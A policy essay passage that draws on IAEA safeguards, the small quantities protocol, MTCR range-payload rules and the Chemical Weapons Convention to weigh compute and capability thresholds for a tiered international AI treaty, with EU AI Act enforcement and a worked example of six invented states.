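The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kg, is larger than the physical minimum for a weapon. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. The IAEA times its inspections so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between two visits. If it adopted the US figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and Moore describes the agency as chronically underfunded. The expense of extra inspections is therefore part of the reason the figure has stayed the same.

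States can try to cheat by borrowing nuclear material from another site during an inspection, installing dummy fuel, or removing small amounts of material over many months. Chips are easier to audit for this kind of cheating because each one can carry its own serial number. Inspectors at a processing plant have to measure dissolved plutonium and allow for measurement error.

Drafters could copy the IAEA's method by fitting the inspection schedule to the time a state would need to train a dangerous model. A site with 10,000 H100s, for example, would need about ten months for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so two visits a year should be enough to detect it. If training efficiency tripled each year, then after two years the same site could train an equally capable model in about a month, and inspectors would have to visit monthly. The IAEA has never faced this problem, because plutonium's explosive properties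 do not change.

### When a state outgrows the small quantities protocol

The closest precedent for moving a state between tiers is the IAEA's small quantities protocol. A non-nuclear-weapon state's agreement with the agency contains detailed rules on reports and inspections. The protocol, whose standard text dates from 1974, suspends most of these rules for a state with very little nuclear material. When the state's holdings pass a limit, the suspended rules take effect.

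The table compares the limits listed in UNIDIR's *Harmonizing the minimum nuclear non-proliferation commitments of States in the Middle East* (2025) with the significant quantities.

| Material | Limit under the protocol | Significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg |
| Uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium | 1 kg | 25 kg |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium (0.5 per cent uranium-235 or less) | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |
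| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes |

Plutonium and enriched uranium share a single limit of 1 kg, so the rules need a way to add them together, much as H100-equivalents do for chips. For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, the formula is:

counted weight = actual weight × 5 × enrichment²

Reactor fuel enriched to 5 per cent counts at 1.25 per cent of its weight (5 × 0.05²), so a state can hold 80 kg before it reaches the 1 kg limit.

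A state could hold almost a full significant quantity of natural uranium and keep the protocol, but natural uranium is useless for a bomb until someone enriches it or irradiates it in a reactor. Both processes need a facility, which is the protocol's other trigger. An AI treaty could similarly combine a fairly generous limit on chips with a trigger for any decision to build a site large enough for frontier training.

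The protocol also has an attribution rule, which counts peaceful nuclear material "within its territory or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere", so a state cannot stay under the limit by storing its material abroad. Under such a rule, Sudland could not avoid a limit by keeping its chips in Norland, although officials would still have to decide who controls a rented chip.

Under the original text, a state with the protocol did not have to tell the IAEA how much nuclear material it had at the start or admit inspectors, so the agency could not check that the state qualified for the exemption. The trigger also came late, since a new facility counted only once it contained nuclear material, and the state could wait until about six months before then to tell the agency about it. According to IAEA figures, 76 states had the protocol in force by 2005. The Arms Control Association reported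 that Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's head, called the protocol "a remaining weakness in the safeguards system".

ElBaradei gave the IAEA's Board of Governors a choice between abolishing the small quantities protocol and revising it. According to UNIDIR, the agency preferred abolition, which would have put all states with comprehensive safeguards agreements under the same rules. The GAO, which audits the US government, also recommended reducing the number of these protocols or eliminating them. The Board chose revision in September 2005.

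IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) contains the revised small quantities protocol. A state under the protocol must now declare all its nuclear material at the start, and inspectors may check the declaration. The state loses the protocol as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility, usually years before any fuel arrives. The equivalent change in an AI treaty would move the trigger from the finished model to the order for the data centre. A state under the protocol still has to report its own decision to build, and UNIDIR notes that routine inspections remain suspended until it does.

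The Board could not impose the new text on states that already had the old one, because each protocol is an agreement between the IAEA and one state. In its report for 2024, the agency counted 15 states with the original version, and it no longer draws conclusions about whether their nuclear material remains in peaceful use. In June 2026, the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) still urged the remaining states to update or give up their protocols. A compute threshold that took over twenty years to revise would be useless for most of that time, so an AI treaty would need revisions that bind every party at once.

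Even a willing state takes time to change tiers. Saudi Arabia, which plans to use nuclear power, announced in 2023 that it would give up the protocol. It applied to do so in July 2024 and aimed to finish by the end of that year (VOA, 2024). Moving up did not bring the most intrusive inspections, which require an Additional Protocol, a separate agreement that helps the IAEA look for undeclared activities. Murphy (2026) reported in September that the agency expected to get "very, very similar" powers in Saudi Arabia, covering enrichment and reprocessing, under a still unfinished bilateral agreement. An AI treaty could avoid a second negotiation by listing all the duties of the stricter tier in advance.

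### Range, payload and drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) classifies weapons by what their design can do. Seven industrial states founded it in 1987, and it now has 35 members. It is a set of shared export guidelines and has no inspectors. Category I covers any rocket or drone that can carry 500 kg at least 300 km, and members normally refuse to export these. A simple early nuclear warhead weighed about 500 kg, and 300 km was a strategically important distance in smaller regional conflicts. Category II includes systems that can fly 300 km with a lighter load, and members decide on those exports case by case.

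A missile can exchange payload for range, because a lighter missile reaches a higher speed on the same fuel. For a short-range missile, roughly:

range ≈ (exhaust speed × ln(mass at launch ÷ mass after burning its fuel) − losses)² ÷ g

The losses are the speed that gravity and air resistance remove, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Suppose Estmark sells a missile with 4,000 kg of fuel, 1,000 kg of structure, an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second and losses of 900 metres per second. It can carry a 1,000 kg warhead only about 270 km, but it can carry 500 kg about 445 km, which puts it in Category I.

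Under the MTCR's technical annex, members take into account that a missile can trade payload for range. They calculate range with full tanks on the most favourable flight path and ignore any limits the owner plans to place on the missile's use.

AI developers can make a similar trade-off between training and inference compute. A treaty that followed the MTCR would judge a model by its best result at any realistic amount of inference compute, regardless of how much its developer normally offers. But nobody can calculate a model's maximum ability the way engineers can calculate a missile's maximum range from its weight and fuel.

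Manufacturers design missiles to fall just below the MTCR's thresholds, and AI developers would probably do the same under a treaty. Russia advertises the Iskander-E, the export version of a longer-range missile, with a range of 280 km and a payload of 480 kg. India and Russia kept the range of their BrahMos cruise missile at 290 km until India joined the regime in 2016, and then extended it.

The MTCR's range and payload criterion has caused more trouble with drones. The Reaper, an American surveillance and attack drone, can carry about 1,700 kg and fly more than 1,000 km. That puts it in Category I with ballistic missiles, although it flies at less than 500 km an hour and is much easier to shoot down. The United States, the criterion's largest user, proposed looser rules for slow drones, but the MTCR works by consensus and the members did not agree. The United States then changed how it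 interpreted the criterion, while the text stayed the same. In July 2020, it announced that it would treat drones slower than 800 km an hour as Category II. In September 2025, it went further and said it would review exports of advanced drones much as it reviews fighter aircraft.

The criterion also misses some weapons that are now very important. Iran's Shahed-136 drone has a warhead of about 50 kg, a tenth of the Category I payload, and Russia has launched thousands of drones of this type at Ukraine. Range and payload are as measurable as they were in 1987, but they are now a weaker guide to which weapons are dangerous. An AI benchmark could also become a weaker guide to danger over time, even if inspectors scored it perfectly.

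Under a clause added to the guidelines in 1993, members should normally refuse to export any missile, whatever its range or payload, if they judge that the buyer intends to use it to deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

### Lists of chemicals and a rule about purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, makes more use of such a clause. It lists chemicals in three schedules, the first of which covers those with almost no civilian use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Each state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research, medicine or protection against attack. This limits a national stock, as a cap on a state's chips would.

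The other two schedules contain chemicals that industry uses. A plant that handles more than a certain amount in a year must declare it, and above a higher amount it is open to routine inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

| Chemicals | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, a substance that incapacitates people | 1 kg | 10 kg |
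| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: precursors (ingredients for weapons) | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3: chemicals made in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

The convention also covers large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, since some of these plants could switch to making weapons. These thresholds direct inspectors to particular plants and do not move a state to another tier. A company could stay under them by dividing production among several sites, but hiding the raw materials and waste would be harder. An AI treaty could copy the gap between the two columns by setting its declaration threshold at about a tenth of its inspection threshold.

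The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose because no list can include every poison. Under Article II, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Diplomats call this the general purpose criterion.

The Chemical Weapons Convention needs its general purpose criterion because its schedules don't list every chemical that can be used as a weapon. Chlorine is on none of them because the world uses huge amounts of it in water treatment and industry. OPCW investigators found that attackers in Syria had used chlorine as a weapon, which still violated the convention. The Novichok nerve agents were not on a schedule either when attackers used one in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. The members added them to Schedule 1 in November 2019, effective June 2020, but the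 general purpose criterion already covered them at the time of the attack.

The criterion is much harder to verify than a tonnage, because inspectors can weigh a chemical but have to infer what its owner intends to do with it. A member that suspects a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice, but none did so in the convention's first 25 years. Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections modelled on the convention's in their AI agreement, which would probably need them more often.

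Quantity is also weaker evidence of purpose for AI than for chemicals. No legitimate use requires five tonnes of sarin, so holding that much is strong evidence of a weapons programme. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP could be for a weapons programme or a chatbot.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, anyone who exceeds the compute limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. This gives inspectors something to measure, but a dangerous project that stayed below the limits would escape the presumption. Article I therefore also prohibits parties from engaging in or permitting activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence.

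This kind of clause suits a prohibition, such as a ban on attacking power grids, better than it suits a tier, because governments would want a tier to depend on a measurement.

### Whether chips are like uranium

The idea of copying nuclear inspection for AI became prominent in May 2023, when OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for projects above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concluded that, with enough preparation, verifying an AI agreement could be about as hard as the nuclear verification that governments had managed.

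Belfield argues that frontier AI resembles nuclear energy because it depends on physical equipment that is detectable, countable, scarce and expensive, and that this equipment has even fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment does. The number of sites supports the comparison. Scher and colleagues put the number of nuclear facilities under IAEA monitoring at over 700, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite a range of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts.

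But Belfield writes that his proposals based on the nuclear analogy would be "much less motivating" if larger training runs stopped producing better models, if algorithms improved significantly, or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. Algorithms have since improved a great deal, though estimates of the rate vary widely, and developers have begun to train across several supercomputers. By Belfield's own criteria, the case for the nuclear model is therefore weaker than it was in 2024.

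Others reject the nuclear model altogether. Afina and Lewis (2023), of the think tank Chatham House, titled their article *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, oppose non-proliferation for AI. They argue that it is hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of building them keeps falling. They also think that confining powerful models to a few companies would create single points of failure, and they would rather strengthen society's defences.

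Their objection is convincing for models. A laboratory that publishes a model's weights still has the model, unlike a state that gives away plutonium, and inspectors cannot recover the copies. The objection is weaker for chips, which nobody can copy and only a few factories can make. It also concerns attempts to stop AI from spreading, whereas a tiered treaty could use a chip count only to decide where to send inspectors.

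Chips differ from plutonium mainly in having many ordinary uses. Few businesses need separated plutonium, so a state's acquisition of 8 kg suggests a possible weapons programme, but a state that acquires 10,000 H100s may just have a growing cloud industry. A "significant quantity" threshold for AI chips would therefore produce many more false positives than the one for plutonium.

How effective AI inspection must be compared with nuclear inspection also depends on how many failures the world could survive. Scher and colleagues note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, which is still generally credited with limiting the number of nuclear states. They believe a single superintelligence built outside their agreement would be as dangerous as a mass nuclear exchange. If they are right, AI inspection would have to work better than nuclear inspection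 has. Someone worried mainly about cyberattacks could accept the NPT's record as a reasonable target.

Arms control offers less encouragement for capability tests. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, as a precedent for numerical limits. That limit applied to a result, the force of the explosion, which each side had to estimate from seismic waves. Although the two governments agreed from the start to use the kiloton as the unit, they argued for years about the accuracy of the estimates, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better ways to measure.

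## Using an input to select states and a capability test to decide

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant's annual tonnage can trigger an inspection, but it doesn't establish whether the plant is making weapons. Researchers have proposed a similar two-step design for AI law, in which an input such as training compute is used to select the models worth examining, and a capability test then determines which duties apply.

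### The dispute over compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, start from the link between a model's training compute and its abilities. More capable models can be riskier because people can misuse them and rely on them more, so failures do more damage. Regulators can also measure training compute early and cheaply. Developers can't easily avoid a threshold without weakening their models, and small firms rarely reach it.

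They conclude that compute is the best available filter, although they call it a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy" for large-scale harm. A developer that crosses the threshold should have to notify the government and test its model, and the results should determine which safeguards it needs. Regulators could require some safeguards before the results are in, as long as they can lift any that the tests show are unnecessary.

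The computer scientist Sara Hooker challenged this use of compute in a 2024 paper. As Heim and Koessler summarise it, she questions whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that thresholds may quickly become obsolete. They reply that she overlooks the purpose of the thresholds, which is to find models that deserve a closer look, not to rank them by danger. They also expect better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. They concede that some models trained with little compute could be dangerous, and leave these partly to other laws.

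Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also supports using a filter, arguing that testing every new model for dangerous abilities would crush start-ups and waste thousands of evaluations on models that obviously pose no such risk. Regulators could select models by their number of users instead, but they would know that number only after release. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, also treats the threshold as a filter and calls for a procedure for updating it. Heim also co-wrote that article, so it is not an independent endorsement.

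Much of the evidence since 2024 supports Hooker. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much and rarely more than 14 per cent. DeepSeek's R1 later exceeded 14 per cent. Transformer suggested a threshold between GPT-4's compute and the larger amount it expected GPT-5 to use. But GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, so a threshold set just above GPT-4.5 would have missed it. In 2025, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, wrote that the correlation between pre-training compute and capabilities had weakened, and that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier.

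Hooker's doubts about the proxy therefore seem more justified than they did in 2024. But capability tests have also had problems since then, and nobody has found another filter that can be applied as early and as easily.

The harder problem for the two-step design is that a test can clear a harmless model the filter selected but can't recover a dangerous one the filter missed. Suppose a treaty's filter selects 90 per cent of dangerous states and 30 per cent of harmless ones. The test then correctly identifies 80 per cent of the dangerous states it examines and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the harmless ones. If the errors are independent:

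dangerous states in the stricter tier = 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%

harmless states in the stricter tier = 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%

Adding a capability test to the input filter cuts false positives to a tenth, but it raises the share of dangerous states that are missed from 10 to 28 per cent. Better algorithms, distillation and inference-time scaling make the filter miss more of these states. Drafters should therefore set the filter's threshold low and use more than one input.

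### Matching the threshold to the purpose

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, and commissioned a report on AI policy. That report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), advises legislators to start from what a rule is meant to achieve. A rule that protects start-ups could exempt firms by headcount or revenue. A rule against misuse could use tests of the relevant abilities, and a rule against widespread disruption could use the number of users. The report says that compute thresholds should not be used alone and may work best as an initial filter, if legislators use them at all.

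The report also considers lag, because a government can't make a developer follow rules about training data if the developer learns only after release that the rules apply. On verifiability, the report cites an earlier AI policy in New York and warns that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them.

A treaty could have two purposes that call for different indicators. One is to identify which states could train the next frontier model, which requires a measure available before training, such as compute stock or planned runs. The other is to stop attacks with existing models, which requires tests of what those models can do, whoever trained them. A single trigger for both purposes would give some states duties that have little to do with the danger they pose. Separate triggers, each with its own duties, would fit better but make the treaty more complicated.

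### The EU's version for models

Article 51 of the EU AI Act combines compute and capability. As ai-act-law.eu reproduces it, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools and benchmarks. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such capabilities.

The European Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, regardless of the compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the criteria include the model's size, its benchmark results and its reach, such as 10,000 registered business users. The Commission can amend the threshold itself through secondary legislation.

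A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that this duty can arise before training ends and that the developer may contest the classification. If the Commission designates a model, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, under the European Commission's *Article 52*.

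This is stricter than a pure filter. A model above 10²⁵ FLOP has the extra duties unless its developer successfully argues that they should not apply, and those duties include reducing risks as well as testing for them. Heim and Koessler still consider the Act largely consistent with their proposal.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but left these rules on schedule.

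The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the safety questions went to about ten companies with the most advanced models, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. She confirmed that the Commission had contacted OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies, among others. By late November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

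As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model by the separate route or published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. The scientists who could alert it form a new 60-member panel, which had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. If a company's answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts' advice on "embedded" evaluations of such models.

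For now, the system relies heavily on what companies declare. Uuk describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, which asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and evaluation results. Capability tests are supposed to correct the compute filter's errors, but so far no known test has overturned the compute presumption or brought a model below 10²⁵ FLOP under the rules.

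### What changes when the subject is a state

Under a treaty, a state that crossed an input threshold would have its best model tested, and it would change tier only if the model reached a set score. The input filter would mainly serve to give governments a reason to accept an intrusive test, rather than to spare start-ups needless tests. A state below the threshold could decline testing without seeming to hide something.

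The EU can fine a company or take its model off the market, but an international secretariat can test a state's models only if the state has agreed. Drafters could borrow the EU's presumption and move a state to the stricter tier 90 days after it crosses the input threshold unless it admits testers. The secretariat would then not have to prove anything about a state that refused. However, a government that wants to protect a military model might accept the stricter tier but refuse the inspections that come with it, and the other parties would have to rely on sanctions such as cutting off its chip supply.

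The treaty also needs a rule on timing, because the filter may select a state months before its model exists. The treaty could impose interim duties, such as a ban on publishing the new model's weights, and lift them if the model scores below the threshold, as Heim and Koessler suggest for companies.

Secret programmes are a more serious problem for a treaty than for domestic law. Transformer doubts that a company would spend hundreds of millions on a model and brazenly lie to its government about it. But a government that wants a secret weapon may spend that much and lie about it, and a company has no reason to fear its regulator when the regulator is helping to hide the training run.

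A low test score should therefore clear a state only if the state can also account for its chips. Suppose a state holds 200,000 H100s and its records account for 60 per cent of their working time. The unexplained time is equivalent to 80,000 chips, which at 40 per cent utilisation could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 37 days.

If chips count towards the state where they are located and models count towards the developer's home state, the filter may also select a state that hosts chips but has no model to test. Drafters could require the host state to name its largest tenants, so that testers could approach the governments of the states where those tenants are based.

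### Six invented states

The table applies each indicator to six invented states. Chips count toward the state where they are located, and runs and models count toward the developer's home state. The threshold for the Epoch Capabilities Index is 160, slightly above the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. In the last column, a state is selected if it crosses the threshold for stock or for the largest run, and moves up only if it also scores at least 160. "FP" marks a false positive and "FN" a false negative.

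| State | Right tier | Stock (100,000 H100-equivalents) | Largest run (10²⁶ FLOP) | Imports (50,000 chips a year) | Index score (160) | Two-step design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host of foreign-owned data centres | Lighter | 400,000: FP | 10²⁴: correct | 150,000: FP | 120: correct | Correct |
| Maker of its own chips | Stricter | 300,000: correct | 3 × 10²⁶: correct | 2,000: FN | 168: correct | Correct |
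| Small state that fine-tunes an open-weight model for attacks | Stricter | 500: FN | 3 × 10¹⁹: FN | 300: FN | 152: FN | FN |
| State that trains abroad | Stricter | 20,000: FN | 2 × 10²⁶: correct | 8,000: FN | 166: correct | Correct |
| State that under-declares (true values in brackets) | Stricter | 80,000 (130,000): FN | 6 × 10²⁵ (1.7 × 10²⁶): FN | 30,000 (55,000): FN | 145 (165): FN | FN |
| Large commercial user with weak models | Lighter | 250,000: FP | 2 × 10²⁵: correct | 90,000: FP | 138: correct | Correct |

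Classifying by imports misplaces all six states, and classifying by stock misplaces five. The two-step design removes both false positives that stock produces, because the test shows that the host and the commercial user have only weak models. Both states must still admit testers, which is less of a burden than the stricter tier's duties but may annoy a government that has done nothing unusual.

The state that trains abroad is placed in the right tier only because the filter includes the largest training run and attributes each run to the developer's home state. If the filter used only stock, the two-step design would miss that state, although the index alone would catch it.

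On these six states, the two-step design makes the same two errors as the largest run or the index alone. The largest run does well here partly because the invented scores rise with training compute. A state with very efficient methods might reach a score of 160 with a run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest run would miss that state, but the two-step design would identify it if the state also had 100,000 chips. The index alone would identify it too, but would require testing models in every member state and waiting until each model was finished.

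Lowering the filter to 75,000 H100-equivalents would help with only one of the two remaining errors, by selecting the state that under-declares. That state could still offer its weaker model for testing, so inspectors would need to account for its chips and look for hidden ones.

The small state has only 500 chips, so a filter low enough to select it would also select many harmless countries. Its fine-tuning run is also tiny. Pistillo and colleagues note that SB 1047 would have covered fine-tuned models only above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, a million times what this state used.

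A treaty could add something like the EU's separate route for such cases. A panel of scientists could send an alert based on satellite images, missing chips, an employee's report or an attack traced to the state. The alert should lead only to an inspection or a test, with the usual consequence for refusing, not directly to a change of tier. The small state would need a test of hacking ability, since its model scores only 152 on the general index. Even then, a successful attack might be the first evidence against the state.
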